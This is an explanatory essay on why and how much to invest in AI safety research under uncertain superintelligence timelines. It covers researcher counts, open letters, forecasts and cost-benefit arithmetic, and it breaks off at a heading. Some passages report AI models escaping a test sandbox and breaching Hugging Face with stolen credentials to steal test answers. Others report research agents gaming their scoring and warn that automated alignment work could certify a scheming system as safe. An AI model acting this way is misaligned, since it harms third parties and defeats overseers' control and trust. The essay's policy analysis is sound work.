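# The case for investing more in AI safety research whatever the timeline, and how AI companies make it

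## Who is calling for more AI safety research, and what would it pay for?

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Since 2023, AI researchers and the employees and heads of AI companies have called for a lot more of it, mostly with superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has built such a system yet. Forecasts of when it will arrive, known as timelines, range from a year or two to several decades. Ideally, a timeline is a probability distribution, with one probability of arrival by 2028 and a higher one by 2040, for example, rather than a single date.

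A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models. People in the field call them frontier companies or labs. They train, test and run their models on compute, meaning specialised chips and time on those chips. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, so developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They can test what the network does, but they understand only a little of why it does it.

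AI safety research includes several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network for the computations behind its answers. Others write evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, or design safeguards that limit the damage when a model misbehaves or a user tries to misuse it. Far more people work on capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

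Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, mentioned a good example of each in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay on his site For Our Posterity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.) The capability example is the skip connection. A layer in a neural network normally takes an input x and passes on f(x), some function of it. With a skip connection it passes on f(x) + x, which helps the correcting signals used in training travel back through the network. Aschenbrenner counted this small hack among the biggest breakthroughs in the field. The safety example is a prototype method for detecting whether a language model is being honest. Its inventors wanted it to work without people marking the model's answers true or false, because people won't know the answers to hard enough questions. They tested it on the models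 available at the time.

### What the money buys

More funding would obviously pay for salaries, but it would not immediately produce more researchers. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers in 2023 but could not find many great ones working on the problem. Part of any increase therefore has to pay for training newcomers or recruiting people from capability work.

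Compute matters nearly as much, because a lot of alignment work is now experimental. To find out whether a training method makes a model more deceptive, a team has to train one model with the method and another without it, and probably repeat the experiment. This takes chips that the company could otherwise use to develop its next product.

Evaluations take both staff and compute, and the field is short of good ones. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, gathered nearly 200 people from labs, universities and governments in Seoul in July 2026. Its write-up, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, reports that evaluators test models with a fraction of the compute used in real deployment, and that models already outperform the experts who grade some benchmarks. A test with little compute can miss an ability that only appears once a customer lets the model work for longer.

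Governments also pay for some of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and develops ways to reduce their risks. In one evaluation, its staff compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, and found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The last item is safeguards on deployed models, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon and monitors that block harmful actions by an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own).

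Some of this spending is research, and some is the ordinary cost of running a product. Spending figures often mix the two. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask whether anybody already knows how to do the work. Companies know how to screen chatbot traffic for weapons questions. Screening gets more expensive as traffic grows, and a company would have to keep paying for it even if its staff never learned anything new. But nobody yet knows how to get a system more capable than its overseers to do what they intend, so work on that problem is research.

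Aschenbrenner drew this line for alignment in particular, separating near-term work to "prevent ChatGPT from saying bad words" from "scalable alignment", the problem of aligning systems whose outputs humans can't evaluate. The labs' standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs like the ones they rated well. Aschenbrenner thought it worked pretty well on the models of 2023, but it depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a future model proposes a business plan with thousands of steps and a great deal of computer code, and its owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any laws. If no human can follow the plan well enough to rate it, the method stops working.

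If a company doubles its safety budget, the total alone does not show whether it doubled its content filtering or the number of people working on scalable alignment. Some work is also hard to classify, because the same team may spend part of a week running an established evaluation on a new model, which is routine, and the rest inventing an evaluation that the model cannot recognise as a test, which is research.

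### How the calls grew

The first call to reach a wide public came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI. The pause did not happen. When the letter came out, ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some of the people listed as signatories denied having anything to do with it.

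Two months later the heads of the leading labs signed a much less specific statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated May 30, carried a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not. The statement made the worry respectable but committed nobody to anything, and it did not mention research, a sum of money or who would pay. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went a little further in the press release and asked for the level of effort that the world had put into the risk of nuclear war.

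Aschenbrenner's essay, from the same year, is more useful on what was missing because it gives numbers. Aschenbrenner took another writer's estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide, thought it generous, and compared it with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. At OpenAI, about 7 of some 400 staff worked on scalable alignment, or under 2%. For DeepMind, the guess was 10 to 20 out of more than 1,000. Anthropic had the highest share, with 20 to 30 people working on alignment and interpretability in a company of somewhat over 100. These were one observer's rough figures, and Aschenbrenner admits that the DeepMind ones were not great. But even if the worldwide estimate were off by a factor of three, safety researchers would still be a small fraction of the field.

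Aschenbrenner was more critical of the work than of the headcount. Aschenbrenner thought many alignment researchers were doing abstract theory with little connection to real models, and most of the rest were working on techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman systems. In Aschenbrenner's view, the labs' most plausible plan was to use AI to help people supervise smarter AI, and to improve the method as they went along, but this was a decent Plan B serving as Plan A. The essay put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad from AI at about 5% over twenty years, and described alignment as a solvable problem on which the field had barely started. Aschenbrenner called for billion-dollar efforts on the scale of the moon landing or Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for covid vaccines, but didn't specify who should fund them. Later in 2023, a group of prominent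 AI scientists asked companies and public funders for at least one-third of their AI research budgets.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand in a new letter, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Safety research had earlier been something to fund while development continued, but under this demand it becomes a condition for going ahead at all.

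Until the summer of 2026, most of the people asking for more time were outside the AI labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces month by month how that changed. On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Its models were by then writing more than 80% of its code, and the company warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Recursive self-improvement is the name for AI systems doing a growing part of the work of building their successors.

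On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, two models got out of a closed test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in order to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

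"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of frontier companies, followed one week later. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that capabilities might begin to outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

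The letter's signatories asked for public support for one kind of safety work, developing the means to slow down and to check that others have slowed down too. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not ask for a larger alignment budget, and the word "alignment" does not appear in the text. Some signatories went further in their own comments. One OpenAI employee wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought.

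The count of signatures depends on the day. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) had 1,134 on July 28, and Willison (2026) had 1,324 by August 2. A tally that Mowshowitz reproduced gives an idea of how they were spread on the first evening:

| Company | Signatories | Staff (from LinkedIn) | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
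| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4% of staff at three companies signed the letter, far short of a majority, and nearly half of all the signatures came from Anthropic. The views of the other 96% are hard to infer because nobody published how many people the organisers had approached. The percentage matters less than the seniority of the signatories, who included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their staff were not defying management by signing it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language.

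Some people wanted a stronger text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, went through the letter clause by clause and called it decent by the standards of 2024. Soares objected most to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because it treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. Soares was less critical of "emerging risks" but found it ambiguous, because a reader could take it to mean either that summer's hacking incident or human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and thought it was necessary to get so many people to sign.

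The requests became more direct on September 4, when the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote to the frontier companies in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the companies, which would bear the cost, to work together on pacing. They thought coordinated efforts like this were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later, the companies' own chiefs joined the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always put a substantial part of its efforts into studying and reducing the risks, but that this was no longer enough. Amodei argued that companies also had to limit how fast capabilities advance, because work on prevention would otherwise fall behind. Amodei attributed this change of mind to the speed-up from recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident, and proposed a three-step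 plan that starts with outside evaluators working inside each lab.

Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study. They now have plenty, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. His call for more time is therefore also a call for more safety research.

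*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed the essay within nine hours, though Hassabis added that the details needed working through. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their call for a slowdown was a bid for rules that favour the companies already on top. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar charge, which Berkowitz (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Anthropic's policy chief did ask for a new law, which would make testing of frontier models compulsory and let the government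 block unsafe ones.

Scientific bodies have mostly avoided recommending remedies, but their descriptions of the problem are similar to the companies' own. The second International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent experts, was published in February 2026. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about the report. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report found that pre-release tests do not always predict how a model behaves in the real world, and that few jurisdictions have begun to make the companies' voluntary safety frameworks formal requirements.

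In July, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned above all, in its *Preliminary Report*, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel added that policymakers need evidence to act, and that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. In the most recent official statement, published on December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

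## Why pay for safety research now if nobody knows when superintelligence will come?

People who want more safety research disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, and many refuse to name a year, but their case for starting now does not depend on the date. Superintelligence might come in two years or in thirty, and nobody can rule out either. Some of the research that would make it safe will take years no matter how many people work on it. The damage from finishing that research a year too late could be permanent, whereas finishing ten years too early would mean only that the world had spent some money sooner than it had to.

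In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people will probably stay unsure when superintelligence will come until it is upon them, and that only crude responses will be possible by then. Ord also warned officials not to respond to disagreement among experts by picking whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year would be irresponsible to plan only for a quiet year, even though a quiet year is more likely.

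The claim that nobody can hurry the research is weaker. Ord's 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, uses the term serial depth for how much of the work has to be done in sequence, as each storey of a skyscraper has to be built before the next. If alignment research is a long chain of results, each of which depends on the one before, a hundred extra people in the final year won't shorten it much. But Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other in the essay, and noted that the examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most. Whether extra people help also depends on the kind of problem. If the solution is one clever idea that a small team could have, ten teams working separately are likely to find it sooner than one. Alignment probably includes problems of both kinds. Money can do least to shorten education, because newcomers need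 years to become good researchers, and OpenAI already had trouble finding enough good researchers in 2023.

The main reason to pay for safety research early is that a government can recover from a wasted research budget but may not recover from a system that nobody can control. The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much spending such a risk could justify. This reasoning holds only if research could make superintelligence safe. If it couldn't, finishing late would do no extra harm, and the money should go to something else, such as preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

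### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project is a small group that became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during that year. The group now expects something similar. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, reports that all its contributors think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The contributors also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which effectively means superintelligence.

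Earlier in the year, the same group thought the world was running behind its scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. But by April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

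Forecasts changed in November mainly because of one report. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Forecasts that move so far in one autumn could move back, and METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

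A larger panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May by AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). It defines AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that they do, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

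The panel answered half a year before METR's report, and at least one of its short-range forecasts already looked too slow. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The panel's 2050 forecast could still be right, since the experts could misjudge coding and still be right that other occupations will take decades.

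Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a forecast somewhere in the middle. He spoke with Kokotajlo on *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from November 27 (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years at 10–20%, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI with a fixed supply of chips and data. If they could, each generation would find ways to get more out of the same chips, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil does not think the evidence is good enough to be confident in this. But both agreed that the gap between their numbers is not huge, and that the world needs a plan that makes sense in either case.

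Each forecaster is also unsure, which a single date hides. When Ord wrote the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo's most likely year for superintelligence was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord's own median, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, was 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord suggested that a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's forecast would summarise it as having no idea when this will happen.

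Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, used this spread to test plans. By his test, a plan is not good if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival of superintelligence would allow, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if it takes longer.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving in 2 years, a 40% chance of arriving in 8 years, and a 30% chance of arriving in 25 years, and that the necessary safety research takes 6 years. If the research starts now, it ends in year 6, before both of the later dates, so it has a 70% chance of finishing in time. If it starts in 5 years, it ends in year 11, before only the last date, and the chance falls to 30%.

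Starting now changes the outcome only in the 8-year case. If superintelligence is 2 years away, the research comes too late even if it starts now, and if it is 25 years away, both schedules leave plenty of time. So in this example, someone who is certain of 25 years has no reason to hurry, and someone who is certain of 2 has no reason to begin a six-year programme. The argument for safety research "regardless of timelines" therefore works for anyone who gives a fair amount of probability to the dates at which an early start would matter, but it doesn't work for every possible date.

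Which dates those are depends on how long the research takes. The table keeps the same three arrival dates and varies the research.

| Length of the research | In time if it starts now | In time if it starts in 5 years | Arrival date behind the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 70% | 2 years |
| 6 years | 70% | 30% | 8 years |
| 10 years | 30% | 30% | None |
| 21 years | 30% | 0% | 25 years |
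| 6 years now, 2 years if it starts later | 70% | 70% | None |

This makes the argument a bit more robust than the six-year case suggests. Safety research projects take anywhere from a year to decades, so nearly any arrival date is a reason to start some of them, though which ones depends on the date.

The last row is a problem for the argument. If research goes three times as fast later on, people who wait 5 years need only 2 years to do it. They finish in year 7, in time for the 8-year case, so starting now has no advantage left. Anything more than double the speed would also let them finish before year 8.

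If research would take d years starting now, but people wait w years and then work k times as fast, they will finish in year w + d/k. In the example, the late starters would have to work six times as fast to finish by year 6. With k = 3 they finish a year later, which does no harm only because the example has no arrival date between year 6 and year 7. If the wait is longer than the research would take today, no speed-up can make up for it.

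People who start now would also benefit from faster research later. By year 5 they would have a year of work left, and at triple speed they would finish it in four months. So if money and researchers were unlimited, there would be no reason to wait. The case for waiting is that both are scarce and may be more useful later.

### Early work may study the wrong systems

One reason to expect more from later work is that researchers will understand the problem better. In 2014 Ord called the lack of this understanding nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making a certain kind of AI safer may find out afterwards that another risk was more important, that the industry would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

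The same worry leads Amodei to think that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The question then, Amodei says, was "what would you do with the extra time?" Amodei compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology, but calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight.

The bacteria comparison is a little unfair to early safety research. Paul Christiano led alignment at OpenAI and, as Patel (2026) notes in *Paul Christiano*, invented reinforcement learning from human feedback there. He developed it years before ChatGPT, on systems much weaker than those of 2023, and the labs still came to rely on it.

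Amodei's reply to the objection also depends on the timeline. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, it will probably be a close descendant of today's models, and what researchers learn from them should mostly carry over. If it arrives in 2035, it may not be a close descendant. Ord pointed out in the Forethought essay that nine years earlier, neither large language models nor the transformer, the network design behind them, existed. Nearsightedness is therefore a weak objection to work aimed at early arrival, but a serious one to detailed work aimed at late arrival.

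In the worked example, starting now can be the better choice even if the early work is more likely than not to be useless. Let q be the chance that work begun now turns out to be useless because it studied the wrong systems, and assume that work begun in 5 years carries no such risk. Starting now then succeeds with a probability of 0.7 × (1 − q), which is higher than the 0.3 from waiting as long as q is below 4/7, or about 57%. But if q were 90%, which is close to Ord's pessimistic guess, the probability would drop to 7% and it would be better to wait.

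### AI may do the research faster

There is now, in 2026, evidence for a threefold speed-up in at least some kinds of research, which in 2014 would have been a convenient assumption for people who wanted to wait. Anthropic reported in April that it had used AI agents to research weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. This setup stands in for humans supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier research and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

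In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (flattering the user), without making the model much less capable. The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained.

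A computer could score the result in each of these tasks, which matters to anyone deciding whether to wait. The agents in the April experiment also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated, according to Anthropic's technical report. The report concluded that the bottleneck for alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. When Anthropic published the August results, it described measuring the success of alignment research as enormously challenging.

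This affects the arithmetic because the slow part of the research limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a computer can grade half of the six-year programme, and AI later does that half ten times as fast while the other half stays at human speed. People who wait 5 years then need 0.3 + 3 = 3.3 years and finish in year 8.3, just too late for the 8-year case, so their chance of being in time is back to 30%. Even if the gradable half took no time, the whole programme would only go twice as fast.

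Automated alignment research could fail in a worse way than being slow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that it could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AI agents doing the research were trying to sabotage it. Before a company hands work over to the next generation of AI, it wants to estimate how likely the new system is to be scheming against it. Researchers can't measure that directly, so they run many experiments on things they can measure and combine the results. AI agents would produce far more of these results than people could, with errors that are harder to spot than human ones. Many of the results might also share the same hidden mistake, in which case they would look like overwhelming evidence but provide little more than a single experiment would.

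*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that takes over the research would itself be the last piece of alignment work that humans do. If they get it wrong, they can't count on the AI to correct the mistake, so they have to solve at least this piece first, however fast the rest goes. Many people in the field are nevertheless relying on something like automation. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

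Anyone who counts on faster safety research should also expect faster capability research. METR's estimate is about exactly this, since it attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Suppose that from year 5 onwards AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast. The last three years of progress before the 8-year arrival then take only one year, and superintelligence arrives in year 6. People who waited finish in year 7 and are late again. People who started now finish four months into the speed-up, with eight months to spare, so the full 40-point advantage returns. (This assumes that the original forecast of 8 years left the speed-up out. If the forecast already included it, moving the date again would count it twice.)

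Automation weakens the case for doing some work now, mainly experiments that an agent could run next year for $22 an hour, but it strengthens the case for work that the agents will depend on, such as evaluations that are hard to game and ways for people to check research they did not do.

### Every field asks for more money

People outside the field have a simpler reason for doubt. Researchers in almost every subject say their subject deserves more money, and the public can't routinely believe them. On this view, a few people should watch AI and tell everyone else if they see trouble coming. Until then, it is better to save the money, because savings grow and people will know more later about how to spend them.

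Readers can reasonably give these calls less weight, including those from lab employees whose teams would grow as a result. But anyone can check the timing argument by putting in their own dates and probabilities, without trusting the people who make it. Some people who see a need to prepare also don't want a slowdown. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause and expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does, but still agrees that the world needs a plan.

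The advice to save works better for money than for expertise. A donor can invest a million dollars and have more in ten years, but a student who goes into another field this year will not be an experienced alignment researcher in five. If all funders wait for the same warning, they will then compete to hire the same few experts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* considers whether philanthropists should spend now or later, and concludes that they should probably spend more now.

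Some of the trouble that people proposed to watch for has already appeared. Models have broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and an independent evaluator has found that AI is speeding up AI development. Someone could reasonably have thought in 2019 that it was enough for a few people to keep watch, and think now that it no longer is.

The objection is stronger against demands for a specific amount of spending. The timing argument can show that some research should start now, but not that a company should spend a third of its research budget on it, or any other specific figure.

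### Which work suits which timeline

If the date is uncertain, funders have to divide their money between early and late scenarios. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that early scenarios should get more than a share proportional to their probability, so an early scenario with a 20% chance should get more than 20% of the money.

Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, so each doubling of the total work should add about the same chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher-year helps ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000. If AI comes soon, the total will be small because there will have been little time to add to it. An extra year of work now therefore helps more if AI comes soon than if it comes later.

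Cotton-Barratt called the problem S if AI of roughly human level came within 20 years, and L if it came 20 to 70 years from then. The value v of a little extra work on each compares as follows:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. The median guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these guesses, extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

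A second model reached the opposite conclusion. It assumed that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost to a field today leaves it 1% larger for good. The value of new work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem, and the median guess was that the late problem had received three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions, expected the truth to lie between them, and weakly favoured more work on early scenarios. The guesses varied so much that swapping one person's for another's could reverse the result. Those for the total amount of work alone ranged from 1.4 to 30.

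The early period in that paper ends in 2035, and many forecasters now think superintelligence is at least as likely to arrive in that period as in the later one. With even odds and the other guesses unchanged, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both favour early scenarios. But the other guesses must have changed too. A lot of safety research now deals with current models, so the early problem is less neglected than it was in 2015, which lowers both numbers.

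The two scenarios also call for different kinds of work. If AI comes soon, Cotton-Barratt favoured working directly on the problem, and was willing to make assumptions about what the AI will look like to solve at least some cases. In 2026 this includes testing current models, fixing failures researchers can already measure, and building monitors and safeguards for agents. Google DeepMind similarly wants safety measures it could put in place quickly.

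Long timelines favour work whose benefits grow over time. Ord's 2014 essay recommended building up the field, improving its organisations and working out its priorities, and leaving most of the specific research for later. Money, influence and supporters are useful whatever the problem turns out to be, so their value hardly depends on predicting it. But when Ord wrote, surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the essay recommended this emphasis for "the next decade", which ended in 2024. Someone who followed that schedule would now be moving towards direct research even without the new forecasts.

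Slow projects can still be worth starting, and Ord's Forethought essay lists foundational research, doctorates, new organisations and books among them. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. A person's best option is often several times as good as the next best, so a 20% loss won't usually change the order. The loss is much bigger on the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, where any project that produces results only after 2027 has a 35–65% chance of coming too late. At 65%, a slow project has to be almost three times as good as a quick one to be worth choosing.

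Another advantage of short-term work is that it often stays useful if superintelligence takes longer than expected. Researchers will probably learn something about later models from a good test for deception in today's, but a doctoral programme that produces its first graduates in 2031 is no help if the crucial year is 2028. Ord nevertheless suspects that people who already work on AI risk are doing too little for the long scenarios, and thinks that governments, universities and the rest of the world are doing too little for the short ones.

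## How much spending could the risk justify?

Uncertain timelines are a reason to start safety research early, but deciding how much to spend on it requires putting a price on the risk. Governments routinely do this when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and Charles Jones of Stanford applied the same method to AI.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) bases a rough calculation on the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. That figure reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person. American GDP per person is around $85,000, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's income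 to avoid that risk. If the danger comes once in the next two decades, they can spread the payment over 20 years, at about 5% of GDP a year.

Even a 1% risk could justify spending that much, because people stand to lose the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years or more, and would be paying with a little over one year of income.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up roughly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by staying home and doing less business. If AI is at least as dangerous as Covid was, similar spending looks reasonable. Jones doesn't rely on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper by Jones and two colleagues suggested that 4% was far too little. They assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

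The case for spending more doesn't depend on caring about people who aren't born yet. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. Longtermists, who think the welfare of far-future people should weigh heavily in today's decisions, have their own argument for preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley point out that democratic governments can't use that argument because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

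### What the timeline does to the amount

As a formula, the rough calculation is

s = dV / (Ty)

where s is the share of GDP to spend each year, d is the risk, V is the value of a life, T is the number of years until the danger and y is GDP per person. With a risk of 1%, a life valued at $10 million and GDP of $85,000 per person, it gives:

| Years until the danger (T) | Share of GDP a year (s) | United States, per year |
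|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.5% | $6.8 trillion |
| 20 | 5.9% | $1.7 trillion |
| 50 | 2.4% | $0.7 trillion |

For a population of 340 million, the total is $34 trillion in every row, and a later date only gives people more years to pay it. The yearly amount therefore varies by a factor of ten depending on the timeline, but it is always above zero.

The 50-year row needs care because the formula gives a life the same value however distant the danger is. Jones's full model lowers that value over time. An average 40-year-old American has 40 years left, and so has no personal stake in a disaster 50 years from now. Spending on such a distant danger would benefit today's children and people not yet born.

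Each of the three percentages is an upper limit for the risk and value of life used, because it is calculated as if the spending would remove the whole risk. Someone who would pay $100,000 to eliminate a 1% risk should pay at most $10,000 for a programme that only reduces the risk to 0.9%.

Even when spending works, the best amount is usually well below the expected loss, because each further reduction in risk costs more than the one before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a result from information security to this kind of question. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. Applying that limit would lower the 20-year figure from 5.9% to 2.2% of GDP, and the best amount could be much lower.

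### Jones's model

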